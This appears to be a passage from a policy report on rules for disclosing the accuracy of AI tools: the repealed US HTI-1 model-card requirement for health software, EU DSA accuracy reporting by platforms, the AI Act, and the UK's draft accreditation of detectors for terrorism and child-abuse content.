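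No current US federal law requires guardrail vendors in general to publish test results before selling their products, and state laws don't appear to either. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers of the most powerful AI models to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new model. It doesn't cover a company that sells only a small guardrail, and covered developers can comply without publishing their guardrails' error rates on outside data.

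## The US disclosure rule for health AI and its repeal

Since January 2025, a federal rule called HTI-1 has required the makers of certified health-record software to tell customers how they tested any predictive tools they supply with it. The government office that wrote the rule has repealed this requirement, effective 28 December 2026, after finding no evidence that anyone used the disclosures. Opponents of the repeal replied that the office had considered the wrong readers and hadn't waited long enough.

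### What developers had to disclose

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services, runs a certification programme for health-record software. The programme is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to participate in some Medicare programmes. More than 96 percent of hospitals and 78 percent of office-based physicians use certified software, according to the National Law Review.

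HTI-1 applied to predictive tools that a developer supplied as part of its certified software, such as a sepsis alert or a score for the risk of readmission. For each one, the software had to provide 31 pieces of information, which the rule calls source attributes. Many people call the whole set a model card. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024), a guide to the requirement, lists them all:

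| Subject | Attributes | Could be marked "not available" |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, funding and type of output | 4 | 0 |
| Intended use, patients and users | 4 | 0 |
| Uses to avoid, known risks and limitations | 2 | 0 |
| Training data, inputs and fairness in development | 6 | 0 |
| How anyone tested the tool on outside data | 4 | 4 |
| Measured performance | 5 | 3 |
| Monitoring and results on local data | 4 | 2 |
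| Updates and corrections | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **31** | **11** |

Several attributes concern external validation. One is the "validity of intervention in data external to or from a different source" than the training data, where "intervention" means the tool. Others cover the source of the external data, the patients represented in it, how the test worked and the "party that conducted the external testing". The performance attributes also include the internal result, so a customer could see both results together if both existed.

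### Whether developers needed an external result

Developers didn't have to run an external test. If they had no external result, the software only had to indicate that the information wasn't available. This option applied to 11 attributes, but the internal result wasn't one of them. But in September 2024, ONC clarified in its guide that developers could enter "Unknown" for any attribute they couldn't fill in, provided they had made a diligent effort to find the information.

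Even a "not available" entry for external validation can be useful, because a hospital that sees it beside an internal AUC of 0.85 knows to ask why there is no outside test, or to run one itself before relying on the tool.

It was harder for a developer to omit a poor external result it knew about. The rule required "complete and up-to-date" descriptions, so entering "not available" would have been false. The attribute for known limitations did not offer that option, and it could also have covered a failed test. From January 2025, developers had to keep the information current, and ONC expected them to add facts that became known later. If HTI-1 had been in force in 2021, Epic would probably have had to show its customers the University of Michigan's result for its sepsis alert.

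The rule still left developers a lot of choice. It set no pass mark, didn't specify how to measure validity, and was unclear about whether a developer with several external results had to show all of them. Under a similar rule, a guardrail vendor could report only an AUC for each test and leave out both error rates.

### Who could see the disclosures and who checked them

The software had to show the attributes to "a limited set of identified users", whom each customer chose from its own staff. Developers didn't have to publish the attributes, and a hospital still choosing a record system had no right under the rule to see them. Developers did have to publish information about how they managed the risks of their predictive tools, according to the *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health-technology association. ONC asked only for a summary, and developers could choose how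 detailed to make it.

The selected staff could also edit the attributes and add new ones. A hospital that had tested a tool on its own patients could record the result in the field for local data, next to the developer's figures. This would have suited the repeated local testing that many researchers recommend. However, developers weren't responsible for the accuracy of anything a customer changed.

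The rule covered tools from other companies less fully. If a hospital bought a sepsis model from another company and connected it to its record system, the record system's developer had to provide fields for the 31 attributes but didn't have to fill them in. The company that sold the model didn't have to fill them in either, unless the record system's developer had chosen to supply the model as part of its own product.

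ONC relied on developers to report their own compliance. A developer told a private certification body that it met the requirement, and the body verified that the developer had made this statement. The body also received the summary of risk management before it issued a certificate. The procedure didn't require anyone to compare the developer's performance figures with the underlying tests. Developers had some reason to be careful, since a suspended certificate would be a serious problem for their hospital customers. But because the entries were inside customers' software, researchers couldn't easily check how many developers had filled in the external-validation fields or how accurately.

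### The repeal

In December 2025, the office, then called ASTP/ONC, proposed to remove all 31 attributes. It also proposed to remove a shorter list for tools based on clinical guidelines, and the requirement to manage the risks of predictive tools. ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025) sets out these changes as part of a larger package called HTI-5. The package followed two orders from President Trump, one to reduce the cost of regulation and another to remove barriers to American leadership in AI.

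ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026. It removes the attributes, although a large majority of those who commented on the issue had opposed removing them, according to *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026), an article in a health AI newsletter. In other respects, the final rule is more modest than the proposal, according to *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification* (Landi, 2026). The proposal would have removed 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria. The final rule removes 14 and revises seven, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026).

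The final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), argues generally that cutting requirements will give developers more time for customers' needs and make it easier for new companies to enter the market. Nonalgorithmic's summary gives three reasons specifically for removing the attributes: clinicians rarely opened them while caring for patients, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. ONC accepted that transparency has value but removed the requirement.

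The EHR Association (2026), which represents developers of health-record software, said it was "pleased" that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations and was still studying the rule. Its statement doesn't mention the attributes, but the association had complained about them in a letter to ONC in April 2025. The proposal relies on that letter for two of its arguments.

### Whether anyone read the attributes

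In the proposal, ASTP/ONC wrote that it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed an attribute. It also knew of no evidence that the disclosures had led a hospital to drop a poor algorithm or test one on local data. It concluded that it had wrongly assumed hospitals and clinicians would find the information valuable when choosing a tool.

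The strongest case against the repeal came from the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), which represents more than 6,000 specialists in health data. Its *Public Comments on the Proposed Rule* (2026) said that the attributes were mainly for the committees that decide which AI tools a health system should use, and that these committees do ask vendors for model cards. AMIA also asked how ONC had searched for evidence, and argued that less than a year of experience was too little to judge the requirement.

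ONC had done little to collect the evidence it said was missing. It requires developers to report usage statistics for some certified functions, but its guide says this doesn't apply to decision support. Developers must test decision support in real-world use, and the results could in principle have shown how often people opened the attributes. Elsewhere in the proposal, ONC cites such tests to show that clinicians use a different feature, noting that Epic's customers had reconciled 66 million medications. But those figures were for 2024, before software with the attributes came into use.

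AMIA had no usage figures either. It cited an American Medical Association survey in which 72 percent of physicians rated performance and validation data as useful, and 78 percent said the same of information about how an AI tool's performance is monitored. These figures don't show that anyone read the attributes, because people often say they want information they never look at. AMIA partly concedes this, saying its physician members might not always look at the information but would be more likely to distrust a tool that didn't offer it.

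The number of people who read an entry can also be a misleading measure of its effect. Suppose a hospital has 3,000 clinicians and a five-person AI committee. The committee reads the entry for a sepsis alert, sees a poor external result and decides not to switch the alert on. Fewer than 0.2 percent of these people have opened the entry, but it has affected the care of every patient the alert would have screened. ONC is probably correct that clinicians lack the time and technical background to read the attributes, but that is mostly irrelevant to whether the committee needs them.

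HTI-1 wasn't ideal for committees, however, because it gave only existing customers access to the information. It could help a hospital decide whether to switch on a tool in software it already had, but a hospital comparing several record systems would have had to ask each developer for it. AMIA suggested that central or public collections of model cards would make comparison easier. They would also have let outsiders check how complete the entries were.

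A disclosure could also be useful even if nobody read it, because a developer might run an external test to avoid showing an empty field. A false entry would also leave a record that a customer or regulator could use later. These effects are plausible, but neither ONC nor AMIA offers evidence that they occurred. ONC could have checked for the first effect by finding out whether developers ran more external tests after January 2025.

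### What disclosure cost

*ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the Department of Health and Human Services expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion. This estimate covers the whole package, most of which has nothing to do with AI, so it doesn't measure the cost of disclosing test results.

Some of the complaints about cost were also about another requirement in the same certification criterion, that software support predictive tools using any item in a standard set of patient data. Developers told ONC that this was expensive and of doubtful value, since hardly any tool would use an item such as the type of a patient's phone number. ONC proposed to shorten the list of items, which it could have done without removing the attributes.

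AMIA argued that removing the requirement would save developers only the cost of keeping entries up to date, because they had already built the screens and gathered the information by the end of 2024. This is a good argument about established developers, but a new company would still have had to do all of that work under the requirement. The cost of updates also rises with the number of tools and how often they change.

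None of this gives a good estimate of what external testing would cost, because HTI-1 didn't require any. A guardrail vendor that already has an internal and an external result could publish both for very little. Getting the external result is much more expensive because the test data has to be labelled. A rule that requires vendors to disclose only the results they already have avoids most of that expense, but it also gives them a reason not to run external tests that might turn out badly.

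When ONC adopted HTI-1, it estimated that better choices of sepsis tools alone could save up to $3 billion over ten years. By late 2025 it had seen no published evidence of such gains and said it understood that they weren't happening. One year is a short time for them to appear, since a hospital would have to read the attributes, choose a better tool, test it silently and set a threshold before any patient benefited. But ONC's estimate also seems optimistic, because it relied on customers acting on information that developers were allowed to mark as unavailable.

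### Rivals that the rule didn't cover

Developers also objected that HTI-1 applied to them but not to many other companies selling similar AI tools to hospitals. In the letter quoted in the proposal, they called this "simply unacceptable". They had a fair point. A hospital comparing sepsis alerts from a certified developer and a start-up might see a poor external result for the developer's alert and no result for the start-up's, and choose the start-up's because its failures were hidden.

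One remedy would be to require the start-up to disclose its results too. ASTP/ONC said it had tried to encourage similar requirements elsewhere but didn't have the authority to treat all such products alike. Guardrails could have the same problem if disclosure were required only for a voluntary certificate, because a vendor with bad results could choose not to apply. A rule that applied to anyone who advertised an accuracy figure would be harder to avoid.

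ONC's argument that other regulators are responsible for safety is weaker. Nonalgorithmic points out that many decision-support tools in record systems fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, as Epic's original sepsis alert did. AMIA adds that 2026 FDA guidance further narrowed the agency's role in some areas. The rule against discrimination would be a poor way to catch a tool that performs equally badly for everyone.

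### Whether contracts can replace the rule

From 28 December, hospitals that want the 31 attributes will have to ask for them. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the attributes into purchase contracts and require them again with every model update. It also advises them to do their own monitoring of the tools and record how often staff override an alert or reverse a tool's output.

A hospital's contract with a vendor can do more than HTI-1 did. It can require an external test instead of accepting "not available", specify the metric, the threshold and the kind of patients, and make the vendor disclose every external result it knows about. It can apply the same terms to a start-up and to a certified developer. If the tool then fails on local data, the contract can give the hospital a refund or the right to end the agreement, which HTI-1 didn't.

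But a hospital needs bargaining power to get these terms, and enough expertise to know what to ask for. A large hospital group may have both, but a small rural hospital may have to accept the vendor's standard contract. A hospital partway through a long contract may have to wait for renewal. AMIA also warns that developers could start charging extra for functions that certification used to require. Its warning is about the whole HTI-5 package, but a vendor could charge for validation reports in the same way.

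Contracts may cost vendors more as well. Under HTI-1, a developer could prepare one set of answers for all its customers. If 200 hospitals each write a slightly different questionnaire, the developer may have to answer all 200. Hospitals could prevent much of this extra work by agreeing on a standard form, and the 31 attributes are an obvious starting point.

Hospitals usually don't learn what other hospitals find out under their contracts. Nonalgorithmic contrasts this with WISeR, a Medicare trial in six states that uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62 percent of requests. Clinicians then reviewed the cases and raised the share to 84 percent, which means they reversed about 58 percent of the AI's decisions not to approve. Medicare also sent compliance demands to four of its six AI vendors without announcing it. The public learned of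 them because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for the records. A private hospital's contract would be much harder to obtain. HTI-1 wouldn't have helped outsiders much either, because developers didn't have to give the attributes to the government.

Contracts are even less likely to work for guardrails. A large platform buying a guardrail service could negotiate the terms above, and it should also ask for the right to publish its own test results. But a small company that downloads Llama Guard has to accept Meta's standard licence, and since it isn't buying anything, it can't refuse to buy if Meta won't tell it more. The people whose messages the guardrail screens have no contract covering its accuracy.

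## Accuracy reporting under European Union law

In the European Union, people can sometimes look up a published accuracy figure for the guardrail that screens their posts. The Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, requires online services to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated content moderation. This duty applies to the service that moderates the content, such as a social network, but not to a company that only sells it a classifier.

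### Who reports and what they publish

The DSA covers almost every service that carries or stores other people's content, though small companies are exempt from the reporting duty. Most services report once a year. Very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, report every six months and must break down their accuracy figures by the EU's 24 official languages.

At first, each service chose its own format. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a common template, which took effect in July 2025. Services must report the accuracy, precision and recall (the true-positive rate) of each automated moderation system, such as a classifier, and explain in a text field how they calculated them. The false-positive rate appears only as an example of what they might add. A service can correct a report, but it must mark and explain the changes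 and keep every version online for five years.

The template does not require a test on data from outside the service. But a platform that tests a purchased guardrail on its own users' posts is in effect validating it externally, so its report could reveal a failure that the vendor never published. The figures can also cover chatbot guardrails. Microsoft describes classifiers that screen prompts to Bing's AI features and says it tracks their precision, recall and error rate.

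Very large platforms must also undergo an independent audit at least once a year and publish the auditor's report within three months of receiving it, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. KPMG counted 17 platforms and two search engines that had this duty in the first year.

The Commission can fine a very large platform up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the DSA. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over its paid blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data, but not over accuracy figures. In July 2026 it accepted X's plan to fix some of these problems (the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026)).

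### Accuracy when harm is rare

When harm is rare, a useful filter can be less accurate than one that flags nothing. Suppose a platform has 100,000 posts, of which 1,000 are harmful, and tries three filters:

| | Flags nothing | Cautious filter | Thorough filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts flagged | 0 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 800 of 1,000 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 0 of 99,000 | 50 of 99,000 | 1,000 of 99,000 |
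| Accuracy | 99% | 99.45% | 98.8% |
| Precision | – | 90.9% | 44.4% |
| Recall | 0% | 50% | 80% |

The thorough filter finds the most harm and has the lowest accuracy. A filter is more accurate than flagging nothing only if it flags more harmful posts than harmless ones. If human moderators check every flag before removing anything, the platform may well prefer the thorough filter, because the 1,000 false alarms take up only the moderators' time.

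Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, found a similar problem in real comments. They built a filter from ten keywords and ran it on 1.7 million comments from news sites, 5.9 percent of them toxic. The filter was nearly 95 percent accurate, compared with about 94 percent for flagging nothing, but it caught only a third of the toxic comments.

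### Measuring precision and recall

Wei and colleagues argue, partly on legal grounds, that "accuracy" in the DSA should mean precision and recall, reported separately. Low precision means that many of the posts a platform removes are harmless, and removing them restricts freedom of expression, which EU law protects. EU law also protects people from discrimination, and low recall means that much hateful content stays up. A single F1 score would not show which mistake a platform was making.

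Precision is fairly easy to measure, because people can label a sample of the removed posts. Recall is harder because it also depends on the harmful posts that nobody removed. To estimate their number, people have to label a sample of the posts still up. If a share p of those posts is harmful, the sample needed to estimate p to within 20 percent of its value, with 95 percent confidence, is:

**n** = 1.96² × (1 − p) ÷ (p × 0.20²)

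That is about 2,250 posts if 4.1 percent are harmful, as in the keyword example, but about 9,500 if 1 percent are and 96,000 if 0.1 percent are. Wei and colleagues worry that labelling on this scale could interfere too much with a company's freedom to conduct its business, which EU law also protects. They therefore propose stratified sampling:

1. Use a classifier to score every post still up.
2. Sort the posts by score into eight groups of equal size.
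3. Have people label 50 posts from each group.
4. Label more posts in the groups where the first labels were most mixed.
5. Average the groups' harmful shares, weighting each group by its size.

In the keyword example, this cut the number of labels from about 2,250 to 940. The classifier only decides where people look, so a poor one wastes labels but doesn't bias the result.

Wei and colleagues then tried the method on personal attacks in six Reddit forums, where it saved between 15 and 42 percent of the labels. Recall ranged from 10 percent in a politics forum to 84 percent in one for legal advice, so an average across Reddit would have been little help to users of either forum. The recall figures are upper limits, because the researchers counted every removed comment as a personal attack, and the figures include removals by human moderators.

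The Commission's template includes precision and recall, but it leaves open two other choices that Wei and colleagues identified. A service can judge posts by the law or by its own rules, and it can test on all visible posts or only on those users reported. The instructions also ask for recall "for automatically removed content", which makes the figure harder to interpret because calculating recall requires looking at content that stayed up.

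### The first harmonised reports

Platforms published their first reports on the new template in February 2026, covering the second half of 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures from eight of the largest. The last column below is calculated from the other three:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of test items that broke the rules |
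|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
| YouTube | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% |
| YouTube (ads) | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | About 59% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible |

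The calculation assumes that a platform's three figures come from one set of items. For each item that breaks the rules, a classifier makes 1 − recall misses and recall ÷ precision − recall false alarms, on average. Dividing the overall error rate by the sum of these gives:

**Share that broke the rules** = (1 − accuracy) ÷ (1 − 2 × recall + recall ÷ precision)

The results suggest that the platforms tested their systems on very different material. Facebook's figures fit a test on ordinary posts, few of which break the rules. TikTok's fit a test on videos and comments that almost all broke the rules. On such a test, a system that flagged everything would have been about 96 percent accurate, which is better than TikTok's system did. Snapchat's precision and recall would give an accuracy of at least 89 percent on any single set of items, but it reported 84 percent, so the three figures cannot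 all come from one set. Snapchat may have averaged the results of several classifiers. Snap's *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026) replaced the original in April, and the Snapchat figures above could come from either version.

Precision depends heavily on the mix of items, as in the earlier example with 7 percent harmful messages. Recall doesn't, but it depends on which harmful items the tester knows about. Facebook may have looked harder for the harmful items it missed, which could explain why its figure is 52 percent and X's is 98.7 percent.

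YouTube is close to the textbook case, since a system that flagged nothing would also have been 98.9 percent accurate on its figures. Those figures imply that YouTube's automated moderation misses 99.85 percent of harmful content, which is hard to believe because the company reported nearly 30 million actions against user content on its own initiative. YouTube probably has an unusual definition of a hit or a miss. Trujillo and colleagues also note that it gave ranges instead of averages in parts of this section.

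### How TikTok and Meta count errors

News coverage of TikTok's report may indicate how TikTok defines recall. According to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, automated systems dealt with 93.8 percent of violating content without prior human review, and TikTok later confirmed 97.6 percent of those decisions. These figures match the recall and precision that TikTok reported. If "violating content" means content that TikTok eventually removed, then recall is the share of removals that software made, and a harmful video that neither software nor staff found wouldn't count as a miss.

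TikTok's precision is still useful to users. Applied to the roughly 112 million items TikTok removed in six months, these rates mean that software made about 2.5 million removals that the company didn't confirm.

The figures can't be compared with TikTok's earlier ones either. Its previous report gave an accuracy of 99.2 percent for the first half of 2025 (TikTok, 2025). The company then changed its reporting to fit the template and began to include comments, so the fall to 91.8 percent doesn't by itself show that accuracy got worse.

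Meta's voluntary *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that Facebook and Instagram wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of all content produced worldwide in one quarter. This figure is easy to misread because it is a share of everything posted, not of removals. If a platform removes 1,000 of 100,000 posts and 100 of those removals are mistakes, it has wrongly removed 0.1 percent of posts, but 10 percent of its removals were wrong.

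The accuracy figures don't yet allow easy comparison across platforms, although the counts of moderation decisions may. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) says people can now easily compare those counts in areas such as scams and cyber violence.

### Smaller languages and new content

The breakdown by language could be the most useful part of the reports, since guardrails can do much worse outside English, as Llama Guard 4 did in Meta's own test. But only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official languages. X covered seven, Pinterest gave no breakdown, and Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead. Trujillo and colleagues contradict themselves about LinkedIn, saying in one place that it covered 22 languages and in another that it reported by country.

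Snapchat said it doesn't generally track the language of content. Country figures are a poor substitute for figures by language, because a filter could work well in Dutch and badly in French and still look adequate in Belgium. Trujillo and colleagues give only each platform's overall results, so their comparison can't show whether any classifier failed in a smaller language. Meta's language files are the best place to check for such failures.

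A failure on new content would be even harder to find. Suppose a classifier catches 90 percent of harmful posts from July to November, then only 30 percent in December because a new kind of scam has spread. If the number of harmful posts is the same each month, the platform would report a recall of 80 percent for the six months. The template doesn't require monthly figures, the vendor's internal result or a pass mark. The DSA sets no minimum accuracy either, whereas UK law can set one for some detection tools. Readers therefore have no standard for deciding whether Facebook's 52 percent is a failure.

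### Checking the reports against other records

Outsiders can check some of the numbers by comparing them with the moderation decisions in the DSA Transparency Database. *From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025) does this for Instagram's first four reports, which predate the new template. In one period, Instagram reported 18.0 million account terminations, while the database had 12.6 million. In the next, Instagram reported 18.5 million and the database had 23.7 million.

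Sekwenz and colleagues also checked whether the totals within each report added up. In the first report, the listed categories accounted for only 4.9 million of 76.3 million removals. They treat this as an inconsistency, but Instagram had labelled the total as including "other violations", so the arithmetic may have been correct, with most removals left unexplained. The second report listed 29.6 million spam removals separately, which suggests that much of the earlier gap was spam.

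Sekwenz and colleagues found that Instagram reported an "automation overturn rate" of 8.4 percent, while TikTok reported an error rate of 1.4 percent. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because an overturn rate counts only decisions that someone reversed. It leaves out missed harm and any wrongful removal that stood.

The yearly audit didn't settle these questions. Sekwenz and colleagues report that Instagram's auditor, Ernst & Young, found the company had no fully standardised way to reconcile its reports with the database. They also say that, by mid-2025, the Commission's investigations hadn't disclosed any specific breach of the reporting rules.

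Large mismatches continued under the new template. Trujillo and colleagues found that LinkedIn reported taking 4.0 million actions on its own initiative under its terms of service, but the database contained about 150,000. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated. Comparing platforms' reports with the database can catch careless reporting, but it can't establish accuracy, since a platform could record the same wrongful removal in both.

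### Whether the duty is too weak or too costly

Davy, an Oxford Internet Institute researcher who used to work on safety data at Canva, argues in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that the DSA mostly requires the wrong numbers. In late 2024, for example, Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in one quarter, to 66.6 million. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. Meta may have been removing more harmless posts, but nobody outside the company could tell how many, because not everyone appeals.

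Davy concludes that platforms should publish precision, recall and the share of viewed content that breaks the rules. He says the regulation behind the template "did not touch on metric definitions", but it does require precision and recall for automated moderation. His criticism still applies to decisions that people make, which the requirement doesn't cover. It also applies to the first reports, because a platform that can choose its own test items has a lot of control over the result.

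Companies have objected to such figures before. In 2019, an expert panel that Facebook had commissioned asked the company to publish precision and recall. Davy says Facebook replied that ambiguous cases would complicate these figures. People disagree about labels, as they did over Epic's sepsis alert, but a platform can publish the policy its labellers followed.

Labelling seems manageable for the largest platforms. If 1 percent of the posts still up were harmful, estimating that share separately in 24 languages would take about 228,000 labels per report. Wei and colleagues' labeller got through 600 comments an hour, and at that rate the work would take 380 hours. If only 0.1 percent were harmful, it would take about 3,800 hours, or roughly four people working full time for six months. Stratified sampling would reduce both figures. Videos would take longer, and separate results for each kind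 of harm would multiply the work. A medium-sized forum would find this much harder, but it doesn't have to report by language.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, applies more directly to vendors. A company that sells a high-risk AI system must make it appropriately accurate for its purpose and declare its accuracy, with the metrics used, in the instructions for use. The instructions must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could lower accuracy. A vendor that knew its system did much worse on data from another source would probably have to say so. But the instructions go to customers, as the disclosures under HTI-1 did, so the public might not see them.

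Most guardrails don't count as high-risk, because the Act's list covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring, policing and monitoring exams, but not content moderation. A guardrail can still be part of a high-risk product, such as a chatbot that assesses job applicants. The company selling the chatbot must declare the accuracy of the whole product, and agree in writing with the guardrail's supplier on the information the company needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source components, probably including the makers of Qwen3Guard and Granite Guardian, are exempt from that agreement.

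The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively.

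## The UK accuracy standard for detecting illegal content

EU law makes platforms publish accuracy figures but sets no minimum. In the United Kingdom, by contrast, the Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, order a platform to detect terrorism and child sexual abuse content with software that meets official standards. The government published these on 4 September 2026 as *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026), where CSEA means child sexual exploitation and abuse. Ofcom's draft of the standards sets no maximum error rate. Under the draft, a product passes if its developer has good enough evidence of how it tested and maintains the product, and nobody has to publish that evidence.

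### When Ofcom can require a detector

The power covers social networks, messaging services and search engines. Ofcom can send their providers a Technology Notice, which requires them to use an accredited product. On a social network or messaging service, the notice can cover terrorism content shared publicly, and child sexual abuse content shared publicly or privately. For child sexual abuse content, Ofcom can instead tell the provider to make its best efforts to develop or obtain a suitable product.

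According to Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annexes 1-3* (2026), before issuing a notice the regulator must get a report from an expert, warn the company and give it a chance to respond. It must also decide that the notice is necessary and proportionate, considering the effects on free expression, privacy and journalism, and whether something less intrusive would work. A notice can last up to three years, and the company may use human moderators alongside the software.

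Developers don't have to apply for accreditation. A product without accreditation can stay on the market, but Ofcom can't order a platform to use it.

### The choice between an audit and a test

Ofcom's *Technology Notices consultation*, from December 2024, proposed auditing every product that applied. Assessors would grade the developer's answers to questions and the documents it submitted. Ofcom also asked about adding a second stage, independent performance testing, for products that passed the audit. Ofcom or a contractor would run each product on data that the developer hadn't seen.

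Ofcom listed ten measures for the second stage, including the true-positive and false-positive rates, precision and speed. The researchers in the IDx-DR trial fixed their pass marks in advance, but Ofcom planned to base each round's marks on the results of the previous round (*Technology Notices Accreditation Feasibility Study*, 2025, written for Ofcom by the consultancy PUBLIC). The first round's marks would come from the first products to pass the audit, so they would be low if those products were all poor.

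In May 2026, Ofcom advised the government to use only the audit. MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reports that Ofcom rejected mandatory independent testing partly because of the cost to itself and to developers. Ofcom also worried that testing would discourage developers from applying. It may still arrange a test before it sends a notice, once it knows which platform would have to use the product.

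### How the audit works

The scoring rules below come from Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annex 10* (2026), the May draft, which the government was free to change before publication. The audit covers four principles:

- **Technical performance:** whether the developer tested the product thoroughly on suitable data.
- **Fairness:** whether the developer looked for bias against groups of people, and whether others can understand the product's decisions.
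- **Robustness:** whether the product is secure, stays reliable over time and copes with attempts to fool it.
- **Maintainability:** whether the developer monitors the product and manages updates properly.

The principles contain 16 objectives between them, and each objective has its own questions. Assessors give an answer five points if the evidence is robust and comprehensive, one point if it has notable limitations, and none if it is missing or seems misleading. The formula is:

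**Score for an objective** = points awarded ÷ (5 × number of questions) × 100

The score for a principle uses the same formula with all of that principle's questions. A product must reach every mark in this table:

| Part of the audit | Pass mark out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Performance Metrics, the first technical objective | 80 |
| Each of the other 15 objectives | 40 |
| Each of the four principles | 60 |
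| Overall score (weights of 30, 30, 30 and 10 percent) | 60 |

The required overall mark has no effect, because a product that scores at least 60 on every principle will also score at least 60 on any weighted average of them. It mattered in the 2024 proposal, which required only 50 for each principle.

These marks measure the quality of the evidence, so a detector with many false alarms and excellent records could outscore a more accurate one with poor records. The developer must report a false-positive rate, but the draft sets no maximum. The developer must also show that it used the results to decide where the product is suitable, and that the product can detect the illegal content. Assessors could therefore mark down a plainly useless detector, but they would have to decide for themselves what level of accuracy is acceptable.

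A product could pass even after failing an external validation. Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annexes 8-9* (2026) gives sample questions, which may change, including five for Performance Metrics. Assessors can give only zero, one or five points per question, so to score 80 (20 of the 25 points), a developer needs full marks on four questions and can get zero on the fifth.

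One of the five questions covers unusual cases and out-of-distribution data. Consistent performance on a varied set of such data can earn five points, while limited tests that show "a significant performance drop" can earn one. A developer whose product showed that drop but earned full marks elsewhere would score 84. The developer might also lose points under other objectives, such as the one on consistent performance across settings, but no rule disqualifies the product because of the drop.

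The audit may also bring back some independent testing. Two of the five sample questions, on overall performance and on unusual cases, give full marks only if someone independent has evaluated the product. Without that evaluation, a developer could get at most one point on each, so it couldn't score more than 68 for Performance Metrics. But the developer would arrange this evaluation itself, unlike the testing that Ofcom rejected.

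Some developers can also have questions removed from their score if they built their product without access to the underlying data. This is reasonable for companies that can't lawfully hold images of abuse, but it means that two accredited products may have been scored on different questions.

### Getting illegal material lawfully

Most guardrail vendors can build an external test by collecting and labelling messages, but collecting child sexual abuse images to test a detector could be a crime. UK law generally bans possessing, making or distributing such images, and courts have held that "making" one includes downloading it, or opening a file if the device stores a temporary copy.

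The Online Safety Act gives Ofcom and those working for it a defence to the offence of making these images when they need to for their online safety work. The defence doesn't cover possession or distribution, for which they would need to show a legitimate reason. Ofcom's feasibility study found that British authorities and a few authorised partners already hold secure collections. Many of the people PUBLIC consulted wanted any tests to run on the tester's own premises rather than in the cloud, and some wanted the data to stay in the UK. PUBLIC found no single organisation that could run the whole scheme, including the tests.

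Terrorism content is easier to hold but harder to label, because definitions differ between countries and whether a video is illegal can depend on its context and purpose. An existing dataset may contain material that isn't terrorism under UK law, so a detector could be marked wrong for correctly not flagging it.

### Keeping the test data unseen and current

Some detectors use hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. They can find only what is in their database, so testing them on new images would be pointless. A classifier that looks for new abuse images needs to be tested on images that were not in its training data, so a shortage of lawful collections affects these classifiers most. Ofcom recognised that developers may already have trained on large parts of these collections. It suggested running further tests before sending a notice,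 using material collected after the developer had submitted its product.

Ofcom also planned to keep the names of its datasets secret and draw samples from larger collections. The samples would include extra harmless items that resemble illegal ones, such as legal pornography or religious content.

For child sexual abuse content, the developer would give the tester a self-contained copy of the product to run inside a secure system. For terrorism content, the tester might instead connect to the developer's service over the internet. That would be simpler, but the test items might then pass through the developer's servers, and the developer could copy them and train on them.

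Even a secret test set becomes outdated, so Ofcom expected to update its data as technology and online content changed. It expected to work on one type of data at a time because collecting and checking the data takes so long. The tester would have to renew licences, add new material and recalculate the pass marks.

The audit can also become outdated. Ofcom has considered making accreditation last four years, but as of May 2026 it had not decided how updates to a product would affect its accreditation. PUBLIC estimated that setting up the scheme would take 6 to 14 months and that each accreditation could take another 4 to 9. If work began in September 2026, the first accreditations would arrive between about July 2027 and August 2028.

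### What testing would cost

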